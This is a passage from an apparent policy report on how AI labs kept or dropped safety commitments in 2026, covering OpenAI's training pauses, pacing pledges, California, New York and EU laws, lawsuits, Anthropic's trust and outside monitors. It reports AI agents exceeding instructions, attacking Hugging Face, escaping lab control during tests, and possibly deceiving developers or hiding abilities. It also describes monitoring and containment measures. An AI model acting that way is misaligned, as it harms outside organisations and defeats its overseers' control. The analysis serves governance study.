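OpenAI has given more than one account of the summer pause. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", referring to the July incident, and that the framework had committed the company to pausing at the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) likewise described the Astra slowdown as required by the framework. But on 1 September OpenAI wrote that it had paused training for two weeks after the incident to harden its infrastructure.

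The dates favour the second account. OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense on 18 August. If the full two weeks had passed by then, the pause began no later than 4 August, but OpenAI did not reach its finding about Astra until the night of 6 August. The halt rule can't have triggered a pause that was already under way, although OpenAI's leaders may have expected the finding.

The September pause is easier to explain because it began on the day of the second incident, and OpenAI announced no new capability rating to justify it. But 北京商报 reports that OpenAI considered this incident less severe than the earlier one, so severity alone doesn't explain an 11-day pause on training, evaluation and any use of the newest models with tools. OpenAI may have become more cautious after July, or felt that more people were watching.

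By 10 August, US lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). By September, there had been resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers, and Altman had told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a pause with its rivals (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026).

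Yet a company that paused mainly for publicity would have announced the pause at the start. OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause after it ended and the September pause five days after it began, and the Wall Street Journal broke the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. Scrutiny could also have influenced OpenAI through its employees. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause.

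The commercial explanation has one good piece of evidence. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in early September because it was short of computing power. A training pause could have freed some chips for paying customers. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra also made business sense, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI's records of how it used the chips idled by the September pause would show whether it profited from stopping. If it used them for ChatGPT, that would not prove a commercial motive, but it would mean OpenAI gave up less by pausing than it seemed to.

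The incidents probably caused both pauses, and the written rule probably shaped how OpenAI treated Astra in August. Scrutiny probably made the company more willing to pause and to talk about it. Commercial interest better explains what OpenAI left running than what it paused. If this is right, the rule was useful but would not have been enough alone, and a company with the same rule but no embarrassing incident might not have paused.

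### What the four leaders endorsed

The industry's slowdown pledges came between OpenAI's two pauses. On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that developers needed to pace the development of new models. He warned that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet, possibly within six months. The heads of three rival labs responded the same day, and Berkowitz recorded their responses.

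| Leader | Statement on 12 September | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Labs should pace development, but by no more than the US lead over China | Unclear, because he set no speed |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | "Dario is right" | Nothing |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | He agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" | Nothing |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | In an interview released that day, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 | A share offering before the end of the year |
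| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The essay pointed the right way, but "the details need working through" | Nothing |

Only Altman's statement about the share offering included a date. He said OpenAI had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. OpenAI has so far kept its promise to stay private this year, with less than four weeks left.

Musk and Hassabis agreed with an argument but promised no action, so their labs could release a new model every fortnight without breaking their word. Their statements may still matter politically. Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, and companies find it harder to lobby against rules that their leaders have praised.

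Amodei's condition about China works like an escape clause. If American companies were six months ahead of Chinese ones, they could slow down by up to six months. But nobody can measure the lead precisely, so anyone who wants to speed up again can argue that it has shrunk.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay, Axios reported. Under this definition, an adequate pause could last two weeks or more than six months. The definition might make pacing easier to check, but only if a lab states its standard before it tests the model, because otherwise the lab can always say it took enough time.

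### What the labs did next

Anthropic's conduct fits Amodei's essay, but the company didn't announce its six-week delay in pretraining until 79 days after the essay. The announcement came three weeks after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. 北京商报 reported in September that Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused some non-essential training.

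OpenAI released at least four models in a little over two months after 12 September. It launched GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *Safety* news page lists a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. Under Toner's definition, this isn't necessarily a breach, because smaller or specialised models may not advance the frontier. GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to reconcile with a slower pace, because it replaced a model that OpenAI had judged unsafe to release only weeks before.

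Alongside the general endorsement, OpenAI made several more specific promises.

| Promise | Conduct by early December |
|---|---|
| Resume training only when "confident that we have additional safeguards" | Resumed after adding blocks at two separate layers, with OpenAI as the judge |
| Put its new safety practices into a framework | Published stage-by-stage rules on 18 November |
| Share concrete policy proposals for pacing "soon" | Published a proposal by 1 December, without the key numbers |

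The November rules are the most substantial of these. OpenAI set them out in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes them in detail. They define three stages for a model: research, use by OpenAI's staff, and public release. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

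During research, OpenAI trains frontier models without internet access and uses its strongest models to look for holes in the containment. Before staff can use a model in their ordinary work, it must pass tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, including some by outsiders for its most capable models.

These reviews move OpenAI towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to operate. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In September OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted. The November rules require a review, but OpenAI has not promised that its arguments will be as rigorous as those for a nuclear plant.

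In August OpenAI had written that after the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. 日本時事新聞 reports that in the incident on 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the job. If this alert was in the most serious class, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours. OpenAI has since built a central system, called Control Room, that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but a person still has to give that order.

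OpenAI promised policy proposals in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The company has since proposed that developers agree on a series of capability limits and show their safeguards work before they pass each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It suggests starting with how well people can monitor a model. One measure of capability would be perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI published the history of its own scores as a step towards a shared measure of progress.

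The proposal would hold every lab to the same limits, which addresses the collective action problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping its pause commitment. But OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be or what a lab would have to do to pass it. Until the labs agree on both, no lab can break the rule. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI promised to develop industry standards "with or without government support", so it can't use a lack of that support as an excuse for delay.

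### When attention moves on

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the pledges were a bid to capture regulators or "an election-season psyop" (Berkowitz). Neither company dropped the subject after the midterm elections on 3 November. OpenAI published its new rules two weeks later, and Anthropic announced its delay at the end of the month.

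That is mild evidence against Sacks's suspicion, but it is little help in judging whether such efforts will last, because AI safety was still front-page news in December. Freedman expected their length and strength to depend on market pressure and the difficulty of verifying alignment inside a company, neither of which has eased.

Five later observations would be more convincing:

- OpenAI publishes a revised framework that keeps the duty to halt, and defines the Critical standard before another kind of capability reaches that level.
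- It pauses training or withholds a model because of a routine test result, without a public incident beforehand.
- It does so just after a rival has released a stronger model, when waiting costs the most.
- It keeps paying for monitoring when chips are scarce and the extra computing power that monitoring needs is a tempting item to trim.
- An outside body with access to OpenAI's records confirms that its models still train without internet access and that Control Room still works.

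A cut to the monitoring budget may be the earliest sign of trouble. If Downs was right that institutions usually survive a loss of interest but receive less money, OpenAI could keep its review stages and published rules for years while checking a smaller share of what its models do. Outsiders would not see this unless OpenAI regularly reported its monitoring coverage, including in quarters when nothing had gone wrong.

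## Laws and legal agreements that hold companies to commitments

A voluntary promise becomes enforceable when a law or contract makes it a duty, lets someone go to court over a breach, and provides a penalty or other remedy. The White House and Seoul pledges did none of this. California, New York and the European Union have since made part of the Seoul pledge compulsory by requiring large AI developers to have a safety framework and follow it. The companies still write the frameworks, so how tightly these laws bind them depends largely on how freely they can rewrite them.

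### The duties in California, New York and Europe

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Write, publish and comply with a framework | Same, but the framework must go into detail | Assess and reduce systemic risks; companies that sign the Code do so through a framework |
| Changing the framework | Publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days | Same | Record what changed and why, and send the new version to the EU's AI Office |
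| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office that makes rules and collects reports | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties began in August 2025, and the power to fine a year later |

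The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Their frameworks must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model, a deadline that the White House and Seoul pledges did not include.

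SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. This is especially useful when only insiders can see whether a company has kept a promise.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, which would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the text with one much closer to California's and left out the ban.

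Legislators also reduced the fines in both states. New York's maximums had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. An analysis on the California Legislature's website shows that late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

A company can meet its duties under Europe's AI Act, which is binding, by signing the voluntary Code of Practice and keeping to it. It can also refuse to sign, as Meta did, and show that it complies in some other way.

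### If a company deletes its pause commitment

Suppose a company's legally required framework includes a promise to stop developing any model whose safeguards aren't ready. The company then deletes the promise and publishes its reason, which is that no competitor has made the same promise.

| | Is the deletion lawful? | Must the company disclose it? | Who can challenge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Yes, publicly, within 30 days | The attorney general, over a missing notice, a misleading reason or an earlier breach |
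| New York, from 2027 | Yes | Yes, publicly, within 30 days | The attorney general, on the same grounds |
| EU, if the company signed the Code | The wording can go, but the company still may not proceed if the risk is unacceptable | Yes, to the AI Office, though not always to the public | The Commission, which can also ask whether the remaining safeguards are adequate |

In the two states, a framework must describe how the company applies safeguards and decides whether to release a model, but it doesn't have to include a pause. The laws also set no standard for a good justification, so a company could simply say that its competitors haven't made the same promise, as long as that is true.

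If the company trained a model without the promised safeguards before it deleted the promise, it broke the law, and the deletion would not undo the breach. However, the 30-day rule leaves a gap, because a company could change its framework on 1 June, release a model on 2 June and publish the change on 1 July. The attorney general might argue that the old version applied until the new one was public, but SB 53 does not settle the point.

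The Code gives more protection because the company can't delete the Code's rule against going ahead with unacceptable risk. The rule is still weaker than it sounds, because the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and the Commission would have to show that they were inadequate.

Penalties do little to change this. Suppose the company earns $20 billion a year and a pause would cost it $200 million. The fine for breaking the promise could be up to $1 million per violation in California (about 26 minutes' revenue) and up to $600 million in the EU. In California, the company could avoid the fine by deleting the promise beforehand, though it would have to give notice and would lose some goodwill. Restoring the old $10 million maximum would not change that choice, because a company that amends its promise in time owes no fine.

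### Following a framework and keeping it strong

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to follow a framework, but not to keep it strong. Like Anthropic's voluntary policy, a legally required framework therefore protects a promise much better against neglect than against leaders who openly decide to weaken it. The laws do strengthen the protection against neglect, because skipping a required test becomes a violation that an employee can report. Silent changes like those Zhu found also become riskier, because a company now violates California law if it makes a material change to its required framework without publishing the change and a justification.

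Requiring companies to follow their own rules may even encourage weaker rules, because a company that can be fined for breaking a precise promise has a reason to write a vague one. New York's law may limit this by requiring companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. The office that will administer the law, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can also demand more reporting, but its powers cover gathering information and don't clearly extend to setting safety standards.

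### Legal frameworks and voluntary policies

Companies also limit their legal exposure by writing two documents. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Williams and Freund mention the compliance framework only in a footnote, but it affects the legal position a good deal. The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped two months later was in the voluntary policy, so SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to publish its reasons, although the company published them anyway.

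OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026. It described its Preparedness Framework as covering practices "that go beyond current legal requirements" and said a new document would deal with specific regulatory duties (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI designates that document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code.

| Promise | Legal framework | Voluntary Preparedness Framework |
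|---|---|---|
| Don't release a model whose remaining risk is too high | Yes | Yes |
| Halt development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No express rule | Yes |
| Admit publicly to relaxing safeguards because of a rival | No | Yes |
| Address large-scale manipulation of people | Yes, though OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" | No |

The legal document's top tier for hacking ability closely matches the Critical level that OpenAI assigned to Astra, but the document does not expressly require OpenAI to stop development when a model reaches that tier. It applies mainly to models OpenAI has already released, though it covers some internal use. The promise most relevant to the summer's pauses is therefore in the document with less legal protection.

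A regulator could try to narrow the gap between the two frameworks by pointing to their wording. OpenAI writes that they "together describe" its practices, and the legal framework refers readers to an appendix of the other for details of how OpenAI governs releases. The legal framework also allows continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable, which suggests that development should otherwise stop. A court might accept these arguments, but OpenAI could reply that it separated the documents so that only one would be binding.

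The separation is defensible. The laws define catastrophic risk in their own way, and a company may want to try stricter rules without being fined if something goes wrong. Companies would also make fewer ambitious promises if each one immediately became a legal duty.

The law also constrains the voluntary policies to some extent. SB 53 prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. OpenAI could lawfully change its halt rule, but claiming to follow the rule while knowingly ignoring it would be illegal.

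### The first allegation under SB 53

SB 53 faced its first public test within weeks of taking effect, before OpenAI had separated its frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had earlier graded companies on the Seoul pledge, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) set out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

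Altman had said that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It read the framework as requiring these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

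OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear. The Midas Project also doubted that OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI accepts that it has no definitive test for this ability and relies on indirect tests and its staff's judgement.

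The legal question is whether OpenAI interpreted its framework or changed it. If the clarification was a material change, OpenAI had to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. If OpenAI misread its own rules, good faith would be only a partial defence, because SB 53 excuses reasonable, good-faith statements that turn out to be false but has no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

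The Midas Project could not take these questions to court, because only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. His office told Nolan it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets", since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

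Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports a larger gap: the July attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. SB 53 requires companies to report a "critical safety incident", but most categories of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. In the same late amendments that cut the fine, legislators had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that caused actual harm. New York copied the definition, so its law has the same gap.

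OpenAI opposed SB 53 but later asked California to extend it to models in training or evaluation. The extension would help, though OpenAI wanted reporting to cover a narrow class of conduct, namely getting past another organisation's security in a way that could compromise that organisation's confidential information.

State officials turned to older laws. In August, a group of attorneys general wrote in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. California opened a formal investigation that month and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). It sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

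On its title page, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under close supervision while failing to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators details of every incident. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

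The suit matters for voluntary promises because it treats a company's safety assurances as statements to customers, which can be misleading under ordinary business law. That approach could apply to policies that a company has kept out of its SB 53 framework. The remedies are also stronger. SB 53 provides fines for breaking a framework, whereas Bonta is asking for an injunction, which could order OpenAI to change how it tests models. But as with SB 53, a company can protect itself from this kind of claim by promising less.

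### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

Delaware and California already had another form of legal authority over OpenAI, because the company began as a charity and attorneys general supervise charities. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The change would make it easier to raise money, but it could go ahead only if the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, did not oppose it.

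Both agreed in October 2025 after securing conditions. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said that the concessions would ensure "safety will be prioritized". The main safety terms concern who makes decisions and what they may consider:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
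- The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, keeps a Safety and Security Committee. It can require safeguards and stop a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.

These terms are more binding than a policy OpenAI can edit. Delaware made its terms conditions of its decision not to object, and California put its terms in a memorandum of understanding with the company. The two attorneys general decide whether to enforce them. Employees, customers and people harmed by a model have no clear right to enforce the agreements.

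The terms don't require any particular test, budget or pause. If OpenAI deleted its halt rule, the committee could still stop a release but would have no duty to. The rule about shareholders is also hard to enforce. A director who wants to release a risky model can argue that the mission requires it, since OpenAI's mission is to bring the benefits of AI to everyone. An attorney general would need meeting minutes, emails or testimony to show that money was the real reason.

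### Two safety schemes for Bangladesh's garment factories

Clothing companies' responses to one disaster allow a rare comparison of binding and voluntary promises. Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed several garment factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. Two groups of Western companies each set up a five-year scheme to inspect their suppliers' factories and get hazards fixed.

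| | Accord on Fire and Building Safety | Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 200 companies, mostly European, and trade unions | Fewer than 30 companies, mostly North American |
| Factories | About 1,600 | More than 600 |
| Force | A contract that unions could enforce through arbitration | Companies made commitments to one another, and unions could not enforce them |
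| Repairs completed, by its own count | About 85% by mid-2018 | 93% by the end of 2018 |
| Duration | Started in May 2013; companies signed successor agreements in 2018, 2021 and 2023 | July 2013 to December 2018 |

In 2016 unions took two clothing brands to the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, claiming that the brands had not done enough to get suppliers' factories repaired. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs. Unlike the Midas Project in California, the unions could start a case without persuading a government to act.

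The repair figures do not show that the binding scheme worked better. The Alliance reported a slightly higher rate, though the two counts are from different dates and cover different factories. Both schemes also stopped their members from buying from factories that refused to make repairs, and dropping the worst factories can raise a scheme's completion rate. The Alliance does show that a voluntary programme with money, inspectors and a fixed end date can deliver most of what it promised.

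The Accord's advantage was that it lasted longer. But no company had to sign the later agreements, so the original contract can't fully explain why so many did. European brands may have faced more pressure from unions and customers at home. The contract did bring in unions, which had a reason to press for renewal after public attention faded, but it could not protect the Accord from local opposition. A Bangladeshi court ordered the Accord's office there to close in 2018, and after a negotiated extension, a new body that included factory owners took over the inspections in 2020.

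Some of this does not carry over well to AI. An engineer can check whether a factory has a fire door or a cracked column, but experts still disagree about how to measure whether an AI model is safe. The clothing companies imposed repairs on suppliers who depended on their orders, while AI companies would be restricting themselves. It is also unclear who would take the unions' place, because garment workers were the people most at risk and had organisations to represent them, whereas a dangerous AI model could harm almost anyone.

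### How durable the laws are

A law also depends on officials who are willing to enforce it. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so they could go unenforced if the attorney general loses interest. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly, but legislators dropped the requirement. New York has done more to protect its law against this risk. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires large developers to pay the cost of administering the RAISE Act, so the new office should depend less on each year's state budget.

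The federal government could also override the states. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Even so, Illinois had enacted its own frontier AI law by October 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

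### The risk of locking in the wrong measures

A longer-lasting commitment is not always better, because it may preserve a poor measure. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a multi-author report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, AI changes so quickly that governments that act early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks.

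A law can lock a company into a commitment that works badly in practice. Anthropic switched from testing every three months to every six after the shorter interval led to rushed work. If a law had fixed the original interval, Anthropic would have had to keep rushing its tests until legislators amended the law.

This is a good argument against writing detailed tests into a statute, but a weak one against SB 53, which leaves the choice of tests to the companies. The usual solution is to schedule reviews, so that a duty stays in force but its content can change. Both state laws require companies to review their frameworks at least once a year. California's Department of Technology must also recommend updates to SB 53 each year, starting by 1 January 2027.

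The department's annual review concerns the three definitions that determine which models and companies SB 53 covers. It does not have to consider the definition of a critical safety incident, which the Hugging Face attack showed to be too narrow. New York's new office can recommend any change to the RAISE Act, but its first report is not due until 2028.

A company can also use a review to weaken its rules. One safeguard would be to keep the old measure in force until the company showed that the replacement reduced the risk at least as much. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have moved to six-monthly tests by showing that slower tests caught more problems. A company that wanted to delete a pause commitment would have to replace it with a measure that reduced the risk at least as much, and could not cite its competitors' behaviour instead. Neither California nor New York requires companies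 to make this comparison.

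## Reserved resources, company boards and outside monitors

The new laws let companies rewrite most of their safety promises. A company can limit its own freedom to do so through four kinds of arrangement, each of which gives someone other than its executives some control over money, appointments or information.

| Arrangement | Lapse it guards against | How a sponsor could get round it |
|---|---|---|
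| Reserved resources | Non-delivery, when a team gets less than the company promised | Count other work towards the total, or amend the pledge |
| A board or trust with power over executives | Withdrawal for commercial reasons | Fill it with sympathetic people, or keep decisions away from it |
| Outside monitors | Quiet abandonment | Refuse access, or improve the documents and not the conduct |
| Freedom for staff to speak | Lapses that only insiders can see | Attach penalties to criticism, or punish it under another rule |

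### A computing-power pledge that outsiders could check

OpenAI's 20% promise did not specify when the computing power was due or which team had to receive it. A better pledge could read like this example for a fictional company.

| Term | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Denominator | On 1 January 2027 the company had 100,000 standard chips in operation. A standard chip is a fixed amount of computing per hour, so several old chips may count as one. |
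| Schedule | The company will reserve 10,000 standard chips throughout 2027, 20,000 throughout 2028 and 40,000 throughout 2029. |
| Recipient | The chips go to the Alignment Research team. Safety tests on products awaiting release do not count. If the team closes, the chips go to whoever takes over its research. |
| Disclosure | Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, the company publishes how many chip-hours it offered and how many the team used. The head of the team signs the figures or publishes an objection. |
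| Shortfall | The company adds one and a half times any shortfall to the next quarter's amount. After two quarters below 80%, it starts no new large training run until it has caught up. |

Because the denominator is fixed, readers can judge how generous the pledge is. The rising schedule would keep the team's share at 10% if the company's capacity doubled every year.

Suppose the team gets only 8% of its 10,000 chips in the first quarter. Over about 2,190 hours, all 10,000 would have provided 21.9 million chip-hours, so the team is short by 20.1 million. In the next quarter the company owes 21.9 million plus one and a half times the shortfall, or about 52 million. That would take nearly 24,000 chips running all quarter. Under its quarterly budget, OpenAI owed the Superalignment team no extra chip-hours after refusing its requests, and outsiders did not learn of the refusals until the team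 had closed.

The company could still cheat by letting product teams interrupt the researchers' work, or by offering chips when nobody can use them. It could also amend the pledge, as Anthropic amended its scaling policy. A contract to supply some of the computing power to an independent laboratory would make that harder, because the laboratory could sue over a shortfall.

A company could also hand over the resources in advance. Anthropic put 846.8 million of its shares, about 5% of the company, into a new Public Benefit Fund (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in October, the shares would be worth about $75 billion. The fund is mainly for charitable donations and may also help people harmed by AI, such as workers who lose their jobs. Because the fund is Anthropic's own, it is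 not a good example of independence. But a company that can set aside this much for charity could do the same for safety research.

The GovAI researchers Williams and Freund suggested a simpler commitment, in which Anthropic would set minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its safety roadmap. They thought this would cost relatively little and make the company noticeably more accountable. A staffing minimum is easier to check than a computing budget because employees know who their colleagues are. But a staffing minimum would not have saved Superalignment, which had about 25 people and too few chips. A spending minimum would cover chips but could reward waste, and a company could meet either minimum by relabelling existing work. A sensible minimum would therefore specify the goal, the people and the computing power.

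There is little direct evidence that reserved resources work in AI companies. The case for them comes mostly from what happened to a team that had none.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A board can stop executives from dropping a commitment if its members want to and the decision reaches them. Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to choose directors who would look beyond profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees whom the company tries to insulate from any financial interest in it. The Trust could at first choose one of five directors and was later to choose a majority, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

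The Trust can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. It chose four before the November 2026 share offering, and its power has no expiry date. Since the offering, the seven founders have jointly held a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for the offering, neither the Trust's share nor the founders' share carries any right to profits. The founders' share disappears once their joint holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

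The Trust has less control over one of its four seats than over the others. When it nominates the "designated" director for that seat, or removes that person without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can object and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) explains. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The Trust can therefore count on filling only three seats without a challenge, the same number as the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

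Employees would not necessarily vote with the founders, because those who joined for the company's mission might side with the trustees. OpenAI's experience suggests that staff have great influence even without a formal vote. In 2023 its employees helped force Sam Altman's return four days after the board fired him, and most of the directors who had removed him then left.

The Trust's influence over particular decisions is mostly indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. An earlier Wall Street Journal article, published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), said the Trust could block important decisions under undisclosed terms. Both descriptions may be right. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops,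 2026) notes that, before the offering, Anthropic had to notify the Trust in advance of some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The Trust could then presumably have tried to stop those actions through its directors.

It is less clear who would decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier discussed the prospectus and said he had not seen an explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board. Anthropic's scaling policy does require the board and the Trust to approve some Risk Reports, but the company can amend that policy.

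The Trust has used its power to appoint directors, most recently in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. There is no public sign that it has removed a director or made Anthropic hold back a model. Dario Amodei, not the Trust, announced the six-week training delay in November.

The Trust has also been slow to use the power it has. Jay Kreps, one of its appointees, resigned from the board in May, and his seat was still empty in late October. So the Trust's four appointees served together for at most seven weeks, and for about five months before the offering, Trust appointees held only three of the six occupied seats. The charter then in force allowed the chief executive to break a tie.

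The trustees' independence is also open to question. The founders helped select the first trustees, and trustees now choose their own successors. In August Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the Trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes to work for Anthropic has a reason not to annoy its executives. Anthropic could remove that reason by barring trustees from working for it for two years after they leave the Trust.

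OpenAI's equivalent is the Safety and Security Committee of its nonprofit foundation, which can halt a release. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board, and neither does Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

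### The AI Safety Index

Outside monitors can make a lapse harder to hide. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is one of the broadest monitoring efforts. For the July 2026 edition, seven volunteer reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as governance and risk assessment. They used evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a company survey. Each reviewer graded each area, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades.

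An average of seven opinions is only a rough measure. If one reviewer raised a company by a full grade in every area, its score would rise by about 0.14 points. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, so two such changes to Google DeepMind's grades would put it ahead. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

The finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or voided their pause pledges is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. The reviewers also argued that these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but this judgement about the changes' effect on the industry is much harder to check.

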